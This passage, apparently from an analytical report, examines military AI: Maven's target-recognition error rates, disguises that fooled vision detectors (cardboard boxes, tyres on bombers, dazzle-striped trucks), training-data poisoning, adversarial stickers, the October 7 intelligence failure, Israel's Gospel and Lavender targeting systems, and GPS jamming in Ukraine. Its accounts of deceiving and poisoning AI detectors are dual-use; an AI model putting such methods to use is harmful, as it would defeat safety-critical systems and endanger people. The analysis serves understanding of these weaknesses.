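| First week of combat trials, December 2017 | About 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of the detections were wrong |
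| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70 per cent success, then 30 per cent |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, human analysts 84 per cent |
| Ukraine, long after Maven arrived there | Ten false detections per square kilometre |

The first two results may both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because a detector can recognise 80 per cent of the real objects and still produce more false alerts than true ones. The results may also come from different trials, since Trajectory Magazine places the first deployment in the Middle East.

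The drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a clear case of distribution shift. People look much the same in both countries, but the background changed from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. The models had evidently learned something about the background, or about how people stand out against it. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble.

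At a rate of ten false detections per square kilometre, an area 20 kilometres by 20 would contain 4,000, and an analyst who took ten seconds to dismiss each one would need about 11 hours. The rate would matter less if analysts looked only at places where another source had already reported something.

Recent figures are scarce. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no error rate. In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on drones had not yet succeeded, although Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told Hendrix that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Steckler found in August 2026 that drones still needed a lot of help from their pilots. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they apply less to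 Maven's work with satellite pictures than to small computers on moving drones.

### High scores for wrong answers

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its own scores implied 90 per cent.

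The 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its own results, though it is sometimes mistaken for its accuracy before the change, for which Simpson gave no figure. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The false confidence made the failure more dangerous, because an analyst who used the scores to decide which alerts to check would have accepted most of the errors. Developers can correct inflated scores only once they have labelled pictures from the new conditions.

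Such pictures are hard to get. Makers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but few people have photographed a Chinese missile from more than one or two angles. Developers sometimes use artificial pictures instead, which can add new angles but may lack details that nobody thought to include. Even a well-trained model can lose accuracy over time, which Manson calls algorithmic drift. In an unaltered model, this happens because the seasons, the cameras and the enemy's equipment change.

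### Boxes, tyres and zebra stripes

Simpson's program failed without enemy interference. The best-known story of a deliberate disguise comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was developing a system to warn infantry of people approaching. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose book *Four Battlegrounds* came out in 2023. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

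For six days marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. The system detected none of them, although Root said "you could hear them giggling the whole time". It had learned what walking people look like, so it missed the marines when they moved differently or hid their shape.

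If the camera had had a 50% chance of detecting each marine separately, all eight would have got through only once in 256 attempts. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though some of them moved in pairs. But the camera had only six days of training, and the marines spent those days learning what it was learning, which an insurgent would seldom know. Scharre himself warned that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even weaker guide to what AI can do now.

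Russia's disguises are better evidence because they were used against a real enemy, though their results are harder to see. In the autumn of 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Ukraine had begun to use missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures, and tyres would change a bomber's outline and heat pattern. A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models had trouble recognising a plane from above once it had tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The remark is good evidence that tyres confuse some software, but Moore gave no figures and did not say that any missile had missed a bomber because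 of them.

The tyres would have been little use against the most damaging attack, because its human pilots would recognise a bomber with or without them. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit more than 40 aircraft. The pilots flew the drones from outside Russia and watched live video over the Russian mobile network, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. AI probably helped them aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, after being trained on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums.

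In late May 2026 Russian trucks began appearing with white stripes over their green paint. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) notes that the stripes covered even the wheels. Ukraine was attacking supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American drone that costs about $6,000. Its operator picks a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint could work because the trucks no longer looked like the pictures used to train the AI. A different, swirling pattern soon appeared on another truck.

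Nobody has published loss rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, which would show whether the paint helps. RUSI, a British defence institute, points out that much depends on sensor quality and whether the drone also has a thermal camera. The paint could even backfire. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), people still fly most battlefield drones and can easily spot a zebra-striped truck. Once Ukraine has retrained its software, the stripes would also mark the truck as military, since few civilians paint their vehicles like that.

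### Corrupted training data

An enemy can also tamper with the training data before the war starts. If it adds false pictures or changes the labels on real ones, the model might learn, for instance, to ignore any truck that carries a certain mark. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, because the model works normally on trucks without the mark.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) lists poisoned training data, false signals to sensors and model theft among the likely ways to attack military AI. The study, based on documents, interviews and a workshop, is about what could happen. She argues that these weaknesses resemble existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow as forces come to rely on AI. She also expects sabotage to be hard to tell from ordinary failure, which may be one reason so few cases are known.

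An enemy may be able to mislead a vision model without breaking into any system, by controlling what appears in its training data. A defence official told Manson that the United States is "basically watching" the Chinese armed forces all the time to get training data. A navy that knows this could, for example, keep a conspicuous piece of equipment on deck in peacetime and remove it when war begins. Whether this would work depends on how much the model relies on that feature, which the navy could only guess.

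### Laboratory attacks and disguises in the field

Researchers have been fooling vision software since the early 2010s. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. People could still see that it was a stop sign, but the software under attack mistook it for a different sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

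Experiments like this overstate the danger in one way, because the researchers usually have a copy of the software, or can try many designs on it and keep the best one. A Russian mechanic with white paint doesn't know which model the next drone carries, and the drone may come from any direction in any light. But the experiments also understate the danger, because researchers often limit themselves to small changes that a person would overlook, while the mechanic can cover the whole truck, hang a net over it or park it in a barn.

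Laboratory attacks show that the weakness exists and often measure it precisely, though under conditions that suit the attacker. Armies have also used disguises in the field, which shows that they think the weakness is worth exploiting. There is still little evidence of the results in combat, such as how many missiles missed or how many trucks survived because the software failed.

### Defences against an enemy who adapts

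A defence may stop the attacks its designers anticipated but fail against new ones. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences and defeated six completely and a seventh in part by designing attacks for each. Those defences protected image software against tiny changes, so the result doesn't apply directly to painted trucks, but the method is the right one for military tests. A convincing test would let one team disguise its vehicles while another retrained the detector, over several rounds, and would count both missed vehicles and false alarms. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon invest in this kind of testing.

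Using several kinds of sensor is probably the best defence against simple decoys. In the earlier example with 200 decoys and no repainting, analysts could accept only alerts confirmed by a heat sensor. If the sensor confirmed 90 per cent of the launchers but only 10 per cent of the ordinary false alarms and of the decoys, which are cold, about 101 alerts would remain, and 81 of them, or 80 per cent, would be launchers. If the enemy then heated the decoys, much as the Serbs did in Kosovo with water warmed by the sun, and the sensor confirmed 80 per cent of them, real launchers would make up only 47 per cent of the confirmed alerts.

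However, the enemy has to pay for those heaters. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that nobody would fall for a simple inflatable F-35 any more, and that a decoy now had to imitate a real plane's signals and daily routine. If he is right, combined sensors make deception more expensive, which matters most to a poor opponent. They help less in finding vehicles hidden in a building, which every sensor may miss.

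Retraining succeeded in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks. American staff collected more satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. Within months the 18th Airborne Corps was passing Ukraine up to 267 possible targets a day. This shows that people can adapt machine vision quickly to a new place when they have plenty of fresh pictures, but not that they can keep up with an enemy who changes disguise in response.

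The outcome of such a contest would depend on which side adapts faster. Moore warned that if it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. If retraining takes two weeks, the software is out of date half the time against an enemy that repaints every four weeks, and always out of date against one that repaints before retraining is finished. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, and someone has to photograph the newly painted trucks first. Repainting a whole fleet also takes time. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government group that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but gave no details.

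Reviewers can recognise most disguises that defeat software, and analysts' score of 84 per cent in the 2024 tests suggests that they make fewer mistakes than software does. But they normally review only what the software has flagged. In the earlier example, they could reject the 99 ordinary false alarms, but they would have to search the other 9,811 objects themselves to find the ten launchers that the software missed. Review also works only if people look properly, and one officer told Manson that his consisted of saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." in quick succession.

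Newer general models, trained on a much wider range of pictures and text, may be harder to fool. A good one would probably recognise a man behind a fir tree, because it has been trained on images of men and trees in many settings. But these models have not replaced Maven's detectors. In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that the language models in the system did not find targets in images. According to CSIS, they can look for patterns across thousands of detections that the older software has already made. They might flag a supposed launcher as a probable decoy because it never moves, but if the older software missed a painted launcher, they would have no detection to work with.

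Running a large model directly on the images would help only if the drone had a powerful enough computer or could reach one over a link the enemy couldn't jam. A model that recognises vehicles in any disguise may also classify too many things as targets. As De Cubber put it, an army that trains its software on military buses doesn't want it to detect school buses as well.

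## Israel's Gaza fence and AI-assisted targeting, 2021–2026

In December 2021 Israel finished a barrier around the Gaza Strip with cameras, radar, remote-controlled machine guns and a wall reaching deep underground. On October 7, 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the barrier using bulldozers, explosives and commercial drones. About 1,200 people died in the attack, and the attackers took 251 hostages. Many commentators blamed the surprise on Israel's trust in technology. In the war that followed, Israel used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Gaza.

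### How Hamas broke through the barrier

Israel built the barrier mainly to stop tunnels, which Hamas had used to get fighters into Israel in the 2014 war. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels, about $1.1 billion, most of it for the underground wall. The fence above ground was a type that had kept migrants from crossing the Egyptian border. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, told the newspaper that the fence's planners had in mind the Hezbollah fighters who climbed a border fence with a ladder in 2006, and did not expect anyone to come with heavy machinery.

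Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young female conscripts, watched the camera feeds and could fire the machine guns remotely. Three observation balloons provided a second view, but all had broken down weeks before the attack, and the army had put off repairs until after the Jewish holidays.

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. on a Saturday that was also a holiday. Rockets drove people into shelters and gave the fighters cover. Drones dropped explosives on the machine guns and on the generators of communications towers, while snipers shot out cameras (Carchidi 2023, *The October 7 Hamas attack*). Hamas also jammed the communications of an Israeli headquarters near Gaza. Bulldozers and explosives then opened gaps for men in pickup trucks and on motorbikes, and a few flew over on paragliders. The military later counted 57 drones, 114 breaches and about 5,500 infiltrators, according to JNS's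 *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The German broadcaster DW, covering the same inquiries, reported more than 60 breaches.

Many of the cameras, guns and alarms that looked like separate safeguards depended on the same towers. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But if all three need the same tower, and an attacker can destroy it half the time, they fail together at least half the time. Eviatar Matania, who founded Israel's national cyber directorate, told Globes that such systems always need backups to avoid a single point of failure.

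Carchidi objects to calling this a high-tech failure. The equipment worked as designed until Hamas destroyed or bypassed it, and there was no distribution shift of the kind that makes a vision model miss a painted truck. He blames the people who relied on the equipment for more than it could do. His account fits the cameras, but a border defence has to keep working under attack. The force as a whole was brittle, because it coped with protests and small raids and then collapsed within hours.

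The underground wall seems to have worked. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports on inquiries that the Israeli military published in February 2025. The investigators found that the barrier had forced Hamas to plan an invasion without tunnels, but also that it had given the army false confidence and led it to post fewer soldiers on the border.

### The warnings

Israel had a great deal of information about Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 in advance. The fullest account is in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American government. More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a 40-page Hamas plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". The plan called for an attack on a sabbath or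 a holiday, in which drones would knock out the cameras before fighters attacked villages and army bases. In July 2022 an intelligence officer briefed senior commanders on the plan and called such an invasion the gravest threat the army faced, but the commanders thought Hamas could not carry it out.

The soldiers watching the cameras reported almost daily Hamas drills near the fence, practice attacks on a replica tank and replica observation posts, and drones flying along the border. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence, reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week to seize Israeli villages. She warned that the plan was "designed to start a war". A lieutenant colonel replied that the plan sounded imaginary to him.

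About six hours before the October 7 attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Senior officers discussed this overnight and decided it was probably an exercise, because Hamas had done the same in earlier exercises. One of them, General Yaron Finkelman, had concluded in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising an attack as an exercise. According to Zitun, Finkelman still mistook the preparations for an exercise at 3 a.m. that day.

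These warnings are the best evidence against the claim that technology caused the surprise. Cameras and listening equipment picked up the preparations, and several of the people using them understood what they had found, but their superiors didn't believe them. Blue's staff in the Millennium Challenge war game also had a good description of the attack before it came.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. Israeli intelligence had reportedly expected an attack around Passover in the spring of 2023, and when none came, officers treated the warning as a false alarm. They may have been wrong, since some reports suggest that Hamas had planned to attack then but called it off after noticing changes in Israel's deployment. Zitun, however, says Hamas wanted more time to prepare its forces. If an enemy cancels an attack because the defenders prepared for it, a correct warning looks like a false one.

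Giora Eiland, a retired Israeli general, told Globes that commanders should have acted even if they thought an attack unlikely. He supposed a 10 per cent chance of an attack. At that probability, preparing is worthwhile if the burden is less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Waking the troops at 4 a.m. and keeping some aircraft in the air for a few hours would surely have been a much smaller burden than that. His argument is a good answer to the excuse that the signs were ambiguous, but it is harder to apply every night for years, because tired soldiers start to ignore alarms.

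### Fewer sources and fewer soldiers

Israel had also cut back on other ways of learning about Hamas:

| Source of information | What changed before October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Informants in Gaza | Harder to recruit after Israel withdrew its settlers and troops in 2005 and Hamas took over in 2007 |
| Phone and other intercepts | In 2021 military intelligence cut the staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting at night and on weekends |
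| Hamas's handheld radios | Unit 8200 stopped listening about a year before the attack because it thought the effort a waste |
| Arabic social media | The army closed the unit that monitored it in December 2021 |

Hanauer and Connell attribute these cuts mainly to Israeli leaders worrying more about Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank. Overconfidence in sensors was another cause. It is unclear how much the radios would have revealed, because Israeli troops found handheld radios on dead attackers, but Hamas reportedly used wired phones for much of the planning. Radio traffic from the drills might have supported the sergeant's warning, though her superiors had already rejected good evidence.

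An informant reported that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Managers at Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, considered the source credible but did not pass the report on. They assumed that more intelligence would follow if Hamas was really about to attack. Trusting a collection system in this way is particularly dangerous because it leads people to treat the absence of further reports as evidence that no attack is coming.

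The army also had few soldiers near Gaza. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Geist Pinfold, 2025) reports 32 battalions in the West Bank and only two around Gaza. Accounts of how many troops the army moved in the last few days before the attack range from two companies to three battalions. The army's regional command had assumed that at worst about 70 people would cross the border, in two places. Roughly 70 times as many came.

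The soldiers who were there had not prepared for an invasion either. An inquiry into one border outpost, where 18 people died, found that the troops had never trained for a large assault and lacked equipment and prepared defences (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF probe*). More soldiers would probably have saved many lives, even if the attack had come as a complete surprise. Reliance on technology therefore explains the weak defence better than it explains the failure to see the attack coming.

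New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* makes a broader case against technology, arguing that the fence put Gaza out of sight for most Israelis, let politicians avoid negotiating with the Palestinians, and served as a showroom for companies selling security equipment. In 2019 an Israeli colonel, Yehuda Vach, warned in a military journal that the fence created an illusion of safety. The magazine's account is persuasive about how a fence can change the way people think. But it also blames years of budget cuts, poor training and political interference in the army, so its evidence does not show that technology was the main cause.

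### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Israeli leaders thought Hamas wanted to govern Gaza in peace, and that money from Qatar and permits for Gazans to work in Israel gave it something to lose. Intelligence officers interpreted new information to fit this belief. When Hamas trained to storm a village, for instance, they assumed it was meant to raise morale or show off.

Hamas encouraged the mistake. Its members knew that Israel monitored Gaza's phone network and, according to Jones and Geist Pinfold, probably said on the phone what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. Collecting more calls does not protect against this, because it also means collecting more deceptive ones.

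The same thing had happened to Israel in 1973 without a smart fence. Military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and it explained away the Egyptian army's preparations until the last day. This suggests that an army can deceive itself without advanced technology. Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department of Israeli military intelligence, compares the two failures in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026). He lists groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and confidence in technology over cultural understanding among the causes of the 2023 failure.

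### What the inquiries found

The military's inquiries of February 2025 put most of the blame on the mistaken view of Hamas. A summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025) also lists overreliance on technological surveillance. One of the inquiries concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That is hard to reconcile with the sergeant's emails, or with the military's admission of at least ten warning signs in two years. Perhaps the investigators meant signs of an attack on that day. Shin Bet published its findings a few days later and admitted that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength, according to Michigan Public (2025).

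In November 2025 a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and found some of them unsatisfactory. According to Israel National News, the panel concluded that the army had enough high-quality intelligence to raise the alarm. The panel also praised the women who had watched the cameras. It did not examine political leaders, so its findings are limited as evidence about the government's responsibility.

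| Inquiry or study | Main explanation | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Hanauer and Connell, September 2024 | Leaders moved resources away from Gaza and ignored warnings | Overconfidence in sensors and intercepts contributed |
| Israeli military, February 2025 | Belief that Hamas did not want war | The barrier created false security and led to troop cuts |
| Shin Bet, March 2025 | A policy of buying calm let Hamas arm itself | Israel overestimated the barrier |
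| Jones and Geist Pinfold, April 2025 | Intelligence agencies deferred to the prime minister's assumptions | Heavy use of technical intelligence, including AI, reduced reliance on human sources |
| Turgeman panel, November 2025 | Failures of concept, intelligence, planning, culture and decisions | Not among its six main causes |

Most of these accounts treat technology as a contributing cause, and none treats it as the main one. They differ on whether politicians or officers were to blame, and their authors often have an interest in the answer. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denies that he had a strategy of keeping Hamas in power, and his government has refused to set up an independent state commission. Critics told Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, that evidence could disappear during the delay.

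### How much of this was AI?

AI had at most a small, indirect part in the surprise. None of the inquiries identifies an AI system that missed the attack or indicated to commanders that all was well. People watched the cameras, operated the guns and rejected the warnings.

The most specific evidence of AI's influence comes from Roni Numa, a retired general who has been investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he said at a public event in July 2026 that he was shocked to learn that serious people in intelligence units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts. The software can transcribe a phone call, but an expert may also notice that a man is joking or speaking for the benefit of anyone listening in. Numa described this belief about the software but did not give an example of a call that it got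 wrong.

Two former senior officers told *The Washington Post* that the emphasis on technology had weakened Unit 8200's "culture of warning". The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, was a leading advocate of AI and had published a book about it in 2021 under his initials. AI may have done harm by drawing talent and money away from the study of Hamas. This is plausible, but nobody has published figures showing how large the effect was.

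The sergeant and some of her colleagues had already connected the drills to the captured plan. The head of military intelligence's "devil's advocate" office, whose job was to challenge accepted views, also reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. Better AI might have connected the drills to the plan too, but someone would still have had to take its warning seriously.

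Israel's intelligence on Gaza was much better suited to bombing than to predicting attacks. Hanauer and Connell note that Israel had collected detailed information on Hamas's bases, tunnels and rocket launchers, which helps an air force choose targets but gives little idea of when the enemy will attack. AI had most of its effect on choosing targets.

### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or another armed group. Most of what the public knows about how the military used these systems comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in November 2023 and April 2024. The second relied on six unnamed intelligence officers.

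Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that the new system produced 100 in a day during an 11-day war in May 2021. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, though some of the increase may reflect a broader idea of what counts as a target, since Abraham's sources said the lists included high-rise blocks and the family homes of junior fighters. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the military reported striking 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it had struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or little more than 100 a day.

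According to the six officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent belonged to an armed group. The army then approved wide use of the list. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no connection to an armed group, or only a loose one. They included police officers, relatives of fighters, men who shared a fighter's name, and people using a fighter's old phone.

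One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. The check would catch the mistake if a target's wife was using his phone, but not if his brother was. Experiments have tested how readily people defer to a machine, but a reviewer with 20 seconds hardly has time to form a separate opinion.

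The 90 per cent figure may also have become out of date. Sariel's book suggests that frequent changes of phone or address can be signs of a militant. Such changes became normal once the war had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes. If Lavender used these signs and nobody adjusted for the displacement, distribution shift would have made it less accurate, and the early sample would not have shown this.

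The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It has confirmed that it uses Gospel but says an analyst examines every recommendation. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence on members of armed groups, and denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

The two sides disagree partly about words, because a database that combines many sources and ranks people by the result could fit either description. They also disagree about a question of fact, whether analysts really checked each target. The six officers' accounts are more convincing than a general statement of the rules because the officers had direct experience and broadly agree. But the officers were anonymous and may have seen only some units during the first weeks, and outsiders have not been able to inspect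 the system or its records.

### Fast targeting against an enemy in tunnels

Hamas had dug several hundred kilometres of tunnels under Gaza. A system that marks buildings can direct a bomb to an entrance or to a house above a tunnel, but it can't easily identify who is below or map how the tunnels connect. Abraham's sources said the army often bombed suspected fighters at home at night because they were easier to find there, and that in the early weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. The military denied having such a policy. If the sources are right, the method would tend to miss the most careful fighters, who stayed underground and away from their families.

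The bombing killed many Hamas commanders, including its military chief, Mohammed Deif, in July 2024, and Hamas lost most of its ability to fire rockets at Israel. But Yahya Sinwar, who had planned the October 2023 attack, survived until October 2024, when an infantry patrol ran into him by chance and killed him.

As in Laos and Kosovo, the enemy's losses are disputed. Israeli officials put the number of dead fighters at about 20,000. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 total deaths. The military disputed the figures. The 8,900 figure is probably a minimum, like the count of wrecked tanks in Kosovo, because analysts could not identify everyone who died in a tunnel or under rubble.

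In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began that October, and it released the last living hostages under the deal. The Israeli military had rescued only eight alive. AI had greatly increased the supply of targets, but Israel probably had a greater need for the locations of the tunnels and hostages, and for a government that could replace Hamas.

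### Hezbollah's pagers

The best counterexample to the idea that simple technology protects the weak comes from Lebanon. Hezbollah knew that Israel could track mobile phones and listen through them, and in February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his followers to get rid of theirs. The group relied increasingly on pagers, the simplest of which receive short messages but transmit nothing that would reveal the owner's location.

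Israeli agents had set up front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. On September 17, 2024, thousands of them received a message and exploded. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people, including two children, and wounded about 3,000, according to Lebanon's health ministry. Ten days after the first explosions, Israeli aircraft killed Nasrallah in an underground headquarters. Jones and Geist Pinfold describe Hezbollah's response as piecemeal and fragmented, though some observers had expected it to fire 3,000 rockets a day in a full-scale war.

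The pagers were a sensible defense against surveillance, the danger Hezbollah knew about. But Hezbollah created a single point of failure by buying thousands of them from one supplier, much as Israel had done with the towers on the Gaza fence. Couriers would not have had this weakness, although an enemy can follow or bribe them. A mixture of phones, pagers and couriers might have been safer than any one alone, but it would have given Israel more ways to listen in.

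The operation depended more on people than on AI. Former agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the wider plot had taken about ten years. Israel probably could not repeat it soon, since Hezbollah now has good reason to take its equipment apart. The attack also weakens the case for blaming October 7 on technology. The same intelligence services, with much the same equipment, penetrated Hezbollah deeply but misunderstood Hamas. They had focused on Hezbollah for years while cutting the staff working on Gaza.

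## Ukraine, 2022–2026: jamming, autonomy and the pace of adaptation

The armies in Ukraine use radio and satellite signals to steer drones, shells and bombs, so they can't give up those signals the way Hezbollah could tell its followers to give up their phones. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides have put great effort into electronic warfare (jamming, faking or locating an enemy's signals). The war therefore shows what happens when signals fail and how long an army needs to find a substitute.

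### How jamming and false signals work

A satellite-guided weapon works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. The signals are very faint when they arrive, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out with noise. Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, noise from a jammer 20 kilometres away is a million times as strong as a signal sent with the same power from a satellite 20,000 kilometres away.

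Without satellite navigation, many guided weapons rely on sensors that measure the weapon's acceleration and turning, and small errors build up quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the position is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after a minute. A miss of that size hardly matters against a warehouse, but a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is 10 metres off.

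An enemy can also transmit false satellite signals, which is called spoofing. If these make a shell's receiver calculate a position 500 metres east of the true one, the shell steers west to compensate and lands 500 metres west of the target. Spoofing may be harder to notice than jamming because the receiver can appear to have good reception instead of losing the signal.

A radio-controlled drone also needs a link that carries the pilot's commands out and the video back. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two kinds of Russian jammer that cut this link. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's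 drone forces.

### How far accuracy fell

The best-known example is Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post in May 2024, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than one in ten did several months later. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 of a steeper fall, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024).

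The two accounts agree more closely on the final accuracy than on how fast it fell. The Ukrainian analysts cautioned that the low figure is imprecise, because gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period and nobody saw where many of them landed. Jamming may not fully explain the decline, because some guided shells that don't use GPS also became less effective, for unknown reasons. Even so, gunners who had needed about two shells per hit now needed more than ten. They abandoned Excalibur, partly because it was also slow to program, and by late 2023 the United States had stopped sending it.

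The accuracy of the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, rose and fell during 2023. Ukraine began using it in February and surprised the Russians, but within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The Americans supplied a version more resistant to jamming in May, the Russians stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. For much of the year, the hit rate was still above 60 per cent.

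Other weapons did better against jamming. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, small American bombs that first arrived in November 2023, hit their targets, although a ground-launched version did badly. Britain's Storm Shadow missile is harder to jam because it also compares the terrain below with a stored map. Officials disagreed about HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. One called it "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, while the Ukrainian government still considered its rockets effective, even though jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. Both views may be partly right, since a miss of that size ruins an attack on a bridge but not on a large depot.

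Excalibur's brittleness did not extend to precision weapons as a whole. Ukraine also found ways to limit the effects of jamming. Its forces began sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS, and in January 2024 its commanders asked for the M26, an unguided rocket that scatters small bombs over a wide area. The M26 is much less precise, but it is a good fallback because it has no guidance to jam.

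Jamming hurt Russia as well. CSIS reports that Ukraine has used it to throw Russian glide bombs up to a kilometre off course, causing them to explode in open fields.

### When the satellite link fails

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. Ukraine also has access to Starshield, a more secure military version. According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), drone pilots use Starshield to intercept Russian drones and to attack depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

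On October 14, 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection above a certain speed, which the first reports put at 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says the limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, while Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports failures at anything from 72 to 161, depending on the unit and the drone. One Ukrainian corps told Reuters that its drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). In that time, a drone travels roughly 300 to 670 metres with nobody steering it.

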